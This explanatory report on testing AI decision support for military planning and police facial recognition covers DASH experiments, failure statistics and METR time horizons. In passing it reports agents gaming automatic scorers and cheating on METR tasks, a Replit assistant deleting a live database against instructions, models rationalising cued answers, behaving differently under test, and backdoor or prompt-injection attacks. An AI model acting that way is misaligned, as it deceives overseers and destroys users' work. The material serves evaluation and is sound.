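The reasoning a model gives for an answer often does not reflect how it reached that answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts a 2023 finding by Turpin and colleagues that models can take an answer from a superficial cue in the prompt and then rationalize it. Suppose an officer asks for an assessment of a convoy and mentions that he suspects a decoy. The model might agree and cite the spacing of the vehicles, even though the officer's remark determined the answer. He would then mistake the model's agreement for independent confirmation of his suspicion.

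In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut models' written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The models could still reach the correct answer, which suggests that the written steps did not always produce it.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions without planted cues. One sign is a model giving the same answer to contradictory questions. If a model answers yes both when asked whether airfield A is closer to the border than airfield B and when asked whether B is closer than A, at least one set of reasons is wrong, even if each looks sensible alone. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more faithful, but not entirely so. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a similar result for QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, from a study that tested only hints inviting the model to agree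 with the user. It also describes research showing that reasoning can appear faithful and still omit a key factor. For example, an explanation of a flight plan could describe the fuel and range correctly without mentioning that the plan ignores the weather.

A model's stated reasons can be useful even if they don't reflect how it reached its answer. If a model proposes a refuelling schedule and the figures add up, the schedule works regardless of how the model arrived at it. But if something other than the stated reasons produces the model's plans, good reasons for one plan are weak evidence about the next. A commander can use the stated reasons to check a single proposal, but needs a record of results before deciding to stop checking proposals.

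### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), to try to measure how good AI-generated plans are. Software companies built tools for battle managers, the crews who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, and the organizers compared performance with and without the tools.

According to Executive Gov (2025), battle managers in the first experiment worked through a scenario with their existing tools, then a similar one with the prototypes. Some of any improvement could have come from practice. Having half the crews start with the prototypes would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the prototypes.

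The second experiment tested software that matches weapons to targets. In the Air Force's own account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that the software's accuracy was "on par" with human performance. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. In one case, 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, and Henley writes that a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent. The higher figure is a projection, and a correction made after seeing the mistakes needs testing on new problems.

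Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, was more cautious. He told reporters that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds while people took 16 minutes to produce three, but that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). The errors were subtle. His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Such a plan would name a target, an aircraft and a weapon, and only someone who thought about the weather would reject it. Claude blamed the two-week development period and expected later versions to improve.

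His account is compatible with the claim of equal accuracy, because people also produce unworkable plans. But the volume makes the solutions hard to check. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. At 70 percent validity, about 90 of those 300 would be faulty, and checking all 300 at one minute each would take a person five hours.

Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in the third experiment, 97 percent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 percent of the human plans.

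| | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2: speed | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 2: quality | "On par" with the software | 70% valid in one case |
| DASH 3: speed | About 19 minutes | Under a minute |
| DASH 3: quality | 48% viable | 97% viable (best tool) |

Henley does not identify who judged the plans, whether they knew which plans came from software, or what "viable" meant. The nearest official definition comes from a 2024 forerunner of DASH, where Colonel Christopher Cannon spoke of options that are "physically possible and tactically sound", as Henley reports in *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation*. Whether a plan is physically possible can largely be calculated, but tactical soundness is a matter of opinion, so readers need to know who judged it.

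A follow-up in May 2026 suggests that the judging may not have been independent. Henley reports in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* that the operators using the tools also served as "expert evaluators", with the developers sitting directly behind them. Although this arrangement is good for improving software, it is a poor way to score it. The Air Force may have used a different procedure in 2025, but it has not described one in its accounts of DASH 3.

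Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, acknowledged in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the comparison also favoured the software in several ways. The organizers gave the crews unfamiliar problems and deliberately put them under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing material, but the company behind the 97 percent tool had cleaned and reformatted all of it for its software. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

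Reporting only the best tool also biases the result upward. Suppose seven equally good tools each produced viable plans 80 percent of the time, and each faced 20 problems. The top score would average about 91 percent by luck alone. Luck of this size could not explain the whole gap between 48 and 97 percent, so the best tool probably was better than these crews at fitting a plan to written data. How it would compare with an experienced joint staff using its normal systems is unknown.

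The weather problem from DASH 2 also remains unresolved. The DASH 3 simulation could not fully include weather, so staff added events such as airfield closures by hand. The 97 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that the software had stopped making the kind of mistake Claude described.

Participants nevertheless came to trust the tools. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen told Henley that she began as a sceptic, but her trust grew when she saw outputs that were "about 80% solutions". This may have been a reasonable response to a useful first draft, but it does not show whether she could find the faulty 20 percent. The later experiments have not answered that question. In July 2026, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the May data was still under way, but also claimed that the results validated the tools' potential to expand the number of "viable options" (*Air Force, Space Force combine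 multiple AI tools in latest battle management*).

### Tests that separate plausible from reliable output

In a better version of DASH 3, the organizers would put every plan into the same format, shuffle the plans, and give them to judges who had not helped write them or build the tools. The judges would apply criteria set in advance, and the organizers would publish every tool's score and retest the winner on new problems. Blind scoring removes favouritism, but judges can still mistake a plausible plan for a good one, so it is better to check against known outcomes where they exist. An agency can turn off a system's web search, ask it about events that happened after its training data ended, and compare its answers with what happened. For plans, a simulation that includes the weather could show at least part of the outcome. The number of test cases needed depends on how rare and how harmful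 the errors are.

Testers can estimate how many flaws judges miss by planting some. Suppose they hide 20 flawed plans among those being judged, including some that rely on infrared weapons under cloud cover, and the judges catch only four. If the same judges found three real flaws in 100 other plans, the true number would be about 15, and a viability score of 97 percent should be about 85. This estimate assumes that the planted flaws are as hard to spot as the real ones. Testers can also change a fact in the briefing, such as a missile's range, and see whether the software changes its plan accordingly. If it still sends aircraft along a route that the longer-range missile now covers, the plan did not properly depend on the briefing.

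Rewording a question is an easier test because it requires no answer key. A tester can reverse a comparison, change the order of the options or remove the hint about a decoy. If the answer changes when the facts have not, something irrelevant is affecting it. Consistent answers prove much less, because a model can be wrong every time. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always answered two or three, although there is only one. Language models can also give inconsistent advice in simulated crises, where there may be no correct answer to compare it with.

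Tracing claims to their sources works for reports that mix many facts. A checker splits the report into separate claims, finds the document cited for each, and reads it to see whether it supports the claim. This exposes invented references and overstated findings, but not omissions or errors in the source itself. A checker tracing the status of the school in Minab to the American intelligence map would have found that the map supported the mistaken claim.

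Finally, testers can check whether a system's confidence predicts its correctness. Steyvers and colleagues group answers by stated confidence, measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If 75 of 100 statements made with 90 percent confidence are true, and 55 of 100 made with 60 percent confidence are true, the gaps are 15 and 5 points, and the average is 10. Testers should run this check on the finished product, because Kalai and colleagues reproduce data showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after post-training.

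A small average gap between confidence and accuracy is not enough. A system that attached 70 percent confidence to every answer and was right 70 percent of the time would have no gap, but its confidence would not help anyone decide which answers to check first. Testers therefore also need to measure the chance that a right answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one. Steyvers's participants scored about 60 percent on this measure.

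## How systems fail in use and how much testing they need

Testers who can score a system's outputs fairly still have to choose which cases to test and how many. The choice of cases depends on how the system might fail, since a test on clear images will not show that a system performs poorly in fog. The number of cases depends on how low a failure rate the testers want to demonstrate, and it is usually much larger than people expect.

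### Six kinds of failure

| Failure | Where it comes from | What users notice | Test most likely to reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar conditions | A change in the world | Sometimes a drop in quality | Cases from places and periods kept out of training |
| Deception or corrupted data | An adversary | Usually nothing | Attacks by a team playing the enemy |
| Sensitivity to small changes | The model | Different answers to the same question | Reworded or reformatted copies of each case |
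| Accumulated errors | A long task | A finished product with an early mistake in it | Complete tasks, with a check on each step |
| Changes after an update | The supplier | New mistakes in familiar work | Old and new versions on the same cases |
| Silent failure | Any of these | Nothing | Planted cases and random audits |

Machine-learning systems are prone to fail in conditions unlike their training data. Probasco and colleagues give the example of models for predicting shopping, traffic and supply chains, which began to fail in 2020 when the pandemic changed people's habits. They also warn that software trained to find flooded buildings in Houston might not work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks very different from above. Testing the software on more images of Houston would not reveal this problem. To find it, testers have to keep whole places, seasons or types of sensor out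 of the training data and then score the system on them. They can only do this with conditions they have data for, so they cannot test a system on the first days of the next war.

An adversary can also cause failures on purpose. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's policy memo on military AI, *AI Decision Support Systems*, describes three ways. An enemy can corrupt the training data so that the model learns something false, feed spoofed sensor data to a sound model during operations, or tamper with a model so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. According to the memo, experiments with frontier models have shown these failures, but it gives no case from the field. They may be rare in practice, or the victims may not have noticed. Accuracy tests cannot find a hidden trigger unless the testers happen to include it, so an armed force also has to control who can alter the model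 and its data.

A trivial change to the input can change the result. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents, meaning software that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a database. They gave each agent five rewordings of every instruction. Many models were still sensitive to the wording, although the latest ones were generally somewhat better. Most handled failed connections and renamed data fields well, even though these might seem likely to cause more trouble.

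Small errors accumulate over a long task. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a guide to the work of the AI testing organization METR, illustrates this with a 20-step task in which any mistake spoils the result. If each step has a 95 percent chance of being right, the whole task succeeds only 36 percent of the time. Raising that to 95 percent would require each step to be right 99.7 percent of the time. Success also declines with length in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. The 20-step calculation is too pessimistic for agents that find and correct their own mistakes. Coding agents can do this by running the code, but an agent writing an intelligence assessment has no comparable way to discover that it misidentified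 a unit on page one.

An update can make a model better on average but worse at something its users relied on. Rabanser and colleagues tested models on GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks involving web browsing and files, and found that some of the newest had become worse at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones. An analyst who checks only low-confidence answers would miss more errors after such an update. The failures can also change while the overall score stays the same. If the old and new versions each fail on 40 of 1,000 cases, both score 96 percent, but the new failures may be ones staff have never learned to look for. Testers should therefore examine every case on which the two versions differ. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends regularly recertifying units that use such software. The Pentagon's 30-day target for fielding new models could make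 that a monthly task.

In a silent failure, the output looks normal. Rabanser and colleagues cite a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice, which a shopkeeper would have had little reason to doubt. Stale data can be just as hard to notice, as with the map entry for the school in Minab. Automatic scoring also misses some silent failures. According to Metavert, METR reviewed runs scored as successful on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16 percent of them illegitimate, because the agents had satisfied the scorer without properly doing the task. To find silent failures, testers have to check outputs that seem fine, including material the system discards.

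### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same chance, *p*, of failing in every trial, and one trial does not affect another. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the statistical "rule of three" puts an upper bound of about 3/n on its failure rate, with 95 percent confidence. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly.) If the true rate were above the bound, the system would get through all n trials without a failure less than 5 percent of the time. Twenty clean trials, which might make an impressive demonstration, rule out only failure rates above about 14 percent (the rule's approximation gives 15).

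| Failures during the test | Trials to show a rate below 1 in 100 | Trials to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

A good system can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the target of 1 in 1,000, it still has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. It would pass 92 percent of the time if the test were 4,740 trials with one failure allowed. It is better to plan the longer test from the start, because extending a 3,000-trial test after one failure gives the system two chances to pass. A system that fails exactly 1 time in 1,000 would then pass about 8 percent of the time instead of 5.

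Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high. Army leaders hope firing units will one day make 1,000 decisions an hour, which at that rate would mean about one failure an hour.

False alarms and misses also need separate tests. Testers need 3,000 real launchers to show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, because tests on harmless trucks only measure false alarms. If only 0.2 percent of vehicles are launchers, as in the earlier satellite example, testers would have to identify about 1.5 million vehicles to find that many.

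### Independent trials in realistic conditions

The rule of three gives far too low an upper bound on the failure rate when trials resemble each other. If a drone takes 100 images on each of 30 flights and a detector gets all 3,000 right, the rule gives a bound of 0.1 percent. But the weather, camera and vehicles hardly change during a flight, so a detector that fails on one image will probably fail on others from the same flight. If the correlation between results within a flight is 0.5, the standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + 99 × 0.5, or 50.5. The 3,000 images are then worth about 59 independent trials, and the bound rises to 5 percent. Testers cannot measure this correlation from a clean record, because without failures they cannot see whether failures cluster. The cautious approach is to count each flight as one trial, which gives a bound of about 10 percent.

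Running the same case repeatedly does not show how a system will perform on other cases, even those that take an expert a similar amount of time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

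Trials must also come from the operating envelope, which is the set of tasks, places, data and conditions for which an armed force has tested and authorized the system. If only 100 of 3,000 failure-free trials took place at night, the upper bound on the failure rate at night is 3 percent. A commander who plans to use the system mostly at night should use that figure.

In war, the enemy chooses many of the cases a system faces. If it discovers that a camouflage net fools the detector, it will put that net on every launcher, and the miss rate could approach 100 percent despite the 3,000 clean trials. Random sampling cannot set an upper limit on the miss rate under attack, so testers have to search for weaknesses as an enemy would. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists attacks to try, including altered inputs, poisoned data and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material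 that the agent will read. Rabanser and colleagues excluded attacks from their study, so a high score on their reliability measures does not show that a system can resist them. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

Strategic decisions cannot provide enough trials of any kind. A government that faced ten serious crises a year would need 300 years to collect 3,000. Thirty crises would take three years and show only that the failure rate was below about 10 percent, and by then the supplier would probably have replaced the model several times. The crises would not be independent, because each side learns from the previous one. Many would also be impossible to score, for the same reason that nobody can classify a warning of an attack that never comes.

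### Average scores and consistency

Two systems that both succeed 80 percent of the time may need very different supervision. One might always succeed on 80 of 100 tasks and always fail on the rest, while the other might have an 80 percent chance of success on every task. Rabanser and colleagues measure this consistency by running each task several times, finding the share of runs that succeed, *p*, and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. The first system scores 1, the maximum, and the second scores 0.36.

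An armed force can learn which 20 tasks the first system fails and leave those to people. It cannot do this with the second system, which will succeed five times in a row only a third of the time. But a consistent system is not always easier to manage. If the second system's errors are independent from run to run and each question has only two possible answers, the majority answer from five runs is right 94 percent of the time. Rerunning the first system only repeats its mistakes, and users may mistake the repetition for confirmation.

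Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and found low consistency in all 15 models. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness where possible. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability measure combines consistency, resistance to small changes and the quality of the model's confidence estimates. Reliability improved moderately in simulated customer service and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of attempting a task.

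These results cover only two benchmarks, with one agent set-up each, and stronger models have appeared since. The customer-service test had 26 usable tasks, because other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50. Removing the faulty tasks improved the models' measured calibration, because a wrong answer key makes a confident correct answer look overconfident. Armed forces that test software against old intelligence reports should expect a similar problem, because some of the reports will be wrong.

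Averages also ignore how harmful each failure is, as accuracy did in the launcher example. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. They keep safety out of their overall score because otherwise an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 percent would look good. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) goes further by keeping all measures separate and calling for a minimum acceptable result to be set before the runs begin. For a targeting system, this would stop an office from offsetting a poor false-alarm rate with high speed.

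### METR's time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, the main measure in METR's widely cited estimates of how much work an AI agent can complete alone. METR first times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve relating each agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50 and 80 percent horizons are the task lengths, measured in human working time, at which the agent's predicted success rates are 50 and 80 percent. Neither horizon measures how long an agent can safely work unsupervised.

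In May 2026, METR put the 50 percent horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Its 80 percent horizon was only about three hours. Metavert gives these values from METR's data file, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
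| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

Claude Opus 4.6 looks twice as capable as GPT-5.2 when measured at 50 percent success, but almost the same at 80 percent. The intervals are wide, so the true gaps could be quite different. Even so, a buyer who needs reliability should not choose between the two based on the 50 percent figure.

Many military tasks would need a success rate far above 80 percent. As a rough illustration, extending the curve for Mythos Preview through the two values in the table gives a 99 percent horizon of about three and a half minutes. METR publishes no 99 percent horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The shape of the curve is also doubtful in this range. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and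 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than those taking two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Extending a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it used. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert. Cheating can also make the figures meaningless. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR obtained about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it excluded those runs and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and it considered none of these figures robust. But when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger suite in January, the new values generally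 fell within the earlier confidence intervals, which supports the method.

The tasks are also what METR calls "cleaner" than most real work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people METR times are new to the project. An intelligence officer's work depends much more on context and has no automatic scorer. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to the suite in November, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that progress is fast and increasingly difficult to measure. The gains were weaker where tasks required judgement. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing a good evaluation differs greatly from advising a commander, but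 both depend on judgement that software cannot score automatically, so the result is a reason for caution about relying on AI for strategic advice.

Figures from inside AI companies suggest that agents do much worse in everyday work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 41 and 33 times longer. However, Naam derived those estimates from a separate capability index, and he adjusted OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. Part of the gap also arises because an expert who knows the project works much faster than METR's newcomers. The exact ratios are therefore uncertain, but METR's own caveats also suggest that agents do worse in everyday work than on its benchmark. Success varied widely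 by kind of work too. OpenAI found that its agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring the training of models but only 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run the models. An armed force would need to measure success separately for each task it wants to delegate.

### Substitutes for operational trials

Where real trials are too few, testers have to combine weaker kinds of evidence. One is historical replay, in which testers give a system the information available before a past event and compare its output with what happened. The data are real and the outcome is known, but a language model's training data may include accounts of the event. A model asked to assess Russian troop movements in January 2022 may predict the invasion of Ukraine because it was trained on reports of the invasion. Removing names and dates may not be enough, since the remaining details can identify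 the event. Testers can limit replay to events after the training data ends, but that may leave them a few months of history and no wars. Replay also cannot show how an enemy would have responded if a commander had followed the system's advice.

Simulation can produce thousands of cases and let a simulated enemy respond, but the rule of three then applies only to failures in the simulator. The DASH 3 experiment lacked realistic weather, for example, and three thousand clean runs under those conditions would not show that the software can plan around cloud. Rabanser and colleagues recommend automatically varying the tests by renaming data fields, reordering responses and injecting faults, which also makes it harder for an agent to look up the answers. This works for faults that designers can list, but not for human behaviour, because researchers have validated few military models that are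 not based on physics. A simulator may therefore reliably show whether a plan leaves aircraft enough fuel, but not whether an adversary will back down.

Component testing divides a decision into parts and tests those with plenty of cases. An agency might have thousands of ship images for testing a detector even if it has experienced only two naval crises. But a system can fail even when its components are good, because their errors accumulate and faults can arise between them. If a detector reports a "possible launcher" and the planning software treats every report as certain, both may pass their own tests while the system recommends strikes on trucks. Testers need at least some trials of the whole system to catch such faults.

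Shadow running comes closest to an operational trial because it uses live cases. Its main weakness is that it is slow. If staff can establish the outcomes of ten cases a day, 3,000 cases take 300 days. If a new model arrived every 30 days, each version would get only 300 cases, enough at best to show a failure rate below 1 in 100. Shadow running also cannot show whether staff would catch the system's errors once they relied on it, or how the system would perform after an enemy adapted to it, because an enemy has no reason to adapt to software that does not yet affect operations.

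Engineers can combine all this evidence in a structured argument called a safety case. It states a claim about the system, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each one. Aviation shows why such an argument is needed when failures must be very rare. Rabanser and colleagues cite a Federal Aviation Administration target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. To demonstrate that by the rule of three, 1,000 aircraft would have to fly continuously for more than 340 years without such an error, so regulators have to rely partly on analysis of the design and its possible failures.

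A safety case covers only the failures its writers thought of, and engineers understand how a wing can break much better than how a large language model can go wrong. The writers may also work for the office that wants approval. A reviewer can ask what result would have disproved each claim and whether anyone ran a test that could have produced it. A safety case for software that advises on war would have to assume that success in replays and simulated crises carries over to real ones, and there are too few real crises to test that assumption.

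## False alarms in surveillance and misses in intelligence triage

Serious crises are too rare to give software a track record, but surveillance systems and the tools that sort intelligence reports handle millions of cases a year. Very few of those cases matter, so a surveillance system with a tiny error rate can still raise mostly false alarms. Triage software can do well on every report analysts see and still rank one they needed too low for them to read.

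### Why most alerts can be wrong

The share of alerts that are correct depends on the base rate, the false-alarm rate and the detection rate, which is the share of sought people or objects that the system flags:

Share of alerts that are correct = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + ((1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)]

Suppose cameras scan 1,000,000 people, and the authorities are looking for 100 of them. The system detects 99 percent of those 100 and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It raises 99 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1 percent of its alerts are correct. A supplier could truthfully call this system "99 percent accurate", and an officer who heard that would probably expect 99 alerts in 100 to be right.

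Better detection would hardly help, because finding all 100 people would add only one correct alert. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent would leave about 100 false alerts, so about half of all alerts would be correct.

### Thresholds, watchlists and second checks

Live facial recognition compares the faces in a video feed with photographs on a watchlist and scores how similar they are. It raises an alert when a score passes a threshold. According to slides by Patrick Grother of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the system's owner sets the threshold to implement a policy.

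*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, shows how much this setting matters. The laboratory used footage from 2022 in which 401 extras and police cadets walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, about ten times each, among ordinary crowds. It ran the footage through Corsight's software and estimated the error rates for a watchlist of 18,000 photographs. The table below applies those rates to a million passers-by, 100 of them on the watchlist.

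| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1 in 830 | 94 | 1,205 | 7% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 1,900 | 92 | 526 | 15% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 5,700 | 89 | 175 | 34% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 1 in 20,000 | 87 | 50 | 63% |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 means missing seven more of the 100 people but prevents more than 1,100 false alerts. The false-alarm rates are rough, however. The figure of 1 in 5,700 comes from seven false alerts in about 4,000 walks, and three people caused all seven.

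Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) explains why the force, which uses Corsight software, kept its threshold at 55. The police chief scientific adviser told the force that a threshold of 51 would raise identifications by 1.7 percent and false alarms by 0.23 percent, which he did not think was necessarily worthwhile. The false-alarm figure applies to everyone who walks past, so among 100,000 passers-by, 70 of them on the watchlist, the change would add about one correct alert and 230 false ones. The 0.23 percent seems to come from the laboratory's full test list of 180,000 photographs. With a list of 18,000, there would be about 23 extra false alerts, and the change would still not be worthwhile unless a miss is much more harmful than a false alarm.

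Each photograph added to a watchlist is another chance for an innocent passer-by to resemble someone on it. At a threshold of 55, the laboratory's estimates amount to about one false match per 100 million comparisons. Cutting the list from 18,000 photographs to 1,800 would therefore reduce the false alerts in the table from 175 to about 18. If the force removed only people who would not have walked past, 84 percent of alerts would be correct. But if it removed names at random, it would also lose about 90 of the 100 people it wanted to find, and the share of correct alerts would stay at 34 percent. A shorter list raises that share only if the people compiling it know who is likely to be in the area.

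A second check multiplies the odds that an alert is correct. In the first example, those odds are about 1 to 101. If a checker confirms 95 percent of correct alerts and 5 percent of false ones, the odds for a confirmed alert are 19 times higher, and the share of alerts that are correct rises from 1 percent before the check to 16 percent among those confirmed.

This works only if the checker and the software make their mistakes independently. An officer who compares the same two photographs is a weak second check, because the software has already selected pairs of people who look alike. An identity document or a fingerprint would be better. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* usefully proposes that investigators test a match by ignoring it and asking what other reliable evidence connects the person to the offence. It describes how police in Oklahoma arrested Kimberlee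 Williams in 2021 after a facial recognition search wrongly linked her to bank fraud in Maryland. Her lawyers say she had never been to Maryland and spent six months in jail.

### Live facial recognition in the field

Intelligence agencies rarely publish how many of their alerts are wrong, but some police forces do. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology reports that 2,067 of the resulting 2,077 alerts were true and led to 962 arrests. According to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged, and spoke to each of the other six for less than five minutes.

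Other results vary more. The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at busy London stations and got one alert, which was false, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group. Eurasia Review gives figures from a 2026 trial in Western Australia. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* repeats a company announcement about deployments since April 2026. The last row below is an older deployment that Big Brother Watch uses as an example.

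| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | False share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | Over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 1 in 300,000 | 0.5% |
| Western Australia, 2026 | Over 905,000 | 209 | 8 | 1 in 113,000 | 3.8% |
| Essex, since April 2026 | 353,000 | 173 | 0 | None reported | 0% |
| British Transport Police | Over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 330,000 | 100% |
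| Metropolitan Police, Oxford Circus, February 2020 | 8,600 | 8 | 7 | 1 in 1,230 | 87.5% |

The Metropolitan Police and the British Transport Police had almost the same rate of false alerts per face. But the Metropolitan Police also got one correct alert for about every 1,450 faces, so nearly all of its alerts were right, while the British Transport Police got no correct alerts.

Big Brother Watch argues that quoting the rate per face lets the police overstate how accurate the technology is. The objection is fair when an officer has to decide whether to believe an alert, because that depends on the share of alerts that are false. But a passer-by who wants to know the risk of a wrongful stop needs the rate per face. The share of false alerts can also mislead when there are few alerts, as with the transport police's 100 percent, which comes from a single alert.

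The same problem affects comparisons over time. The South East Londoner reports, based on deployment records, that the share of the Metropolitan Police's alerts that were false fell from 87.5 percent in 2020 to 0.56 percent in 2025. The 2020 figure is exactly seven in eight, so it may come from Oxford Circus alone. If that deployment was typical, false alerts per face scanned have since fallen about 240-fold and correct alerts per face scanned have risen about sixfold. Better software could explain much of the fall in false alerts, but the rise in correct alerts is probably due more to the choice of watchlists and places.

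Essex Police count an alert as "true" when the face on camera and the watchlist photograph show the same person. They call it "confirmed" only after officers have stopped the person and established who it is. Officers intervened after 143 of the 173 recent alerts, so for at least 30, the claim of no false matches depends on somebody's judgement of two images. Even a correct match does not by itself justify an arrest, since some people are on watchlists so that officers can check whether they are obeying a court order.

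Errors may also fall unevenly by race. Eight of the ten people whom the Metropolitan Police's system wrongly flagged were black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. But the National Physical Laboratory did find a statistically significant difference when it tested the Corsight software. At a threshold of 50, with the full list of 180,000 photographs, the software wrongly flagged black participants on 1.71 percent of walks and white participants on none. At 55 the difference was no longer significant, and the laboratory judged the software equitable. But there were only seven false alerts at that threshold, so the test could hardly have detected a difference. To find out whether errors fall unevenly in practice, forces would have to pool their false alerts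 over several years.

### How many people the cameras miss

None of these field results include a miss rate, because nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past without triggering an alert. Testers can measure this only by sending known people past the cameras, and two such tests of the Corsight software produced very different results. The National Physical Laboratory found a detection rate of 89 percent at a threshold of 55. University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past live cameras in Chelmsford, and the system identified only about half of those on the watchlist, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*.

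The laboratory tested under favourable conditions. It filmed on bright days, asked participants not to look down at their phones as they approached, and used watchlist photographs taken the same day. Even then, detection rates ranged from 84 to 93 percent between filming days. A real watchlist may contain pictures that are years old, and people avoiding the police may keep their heads down. The Cambridge figure is probably a better guide to performance on bad days, although neither test included people trying to evade the cameras.

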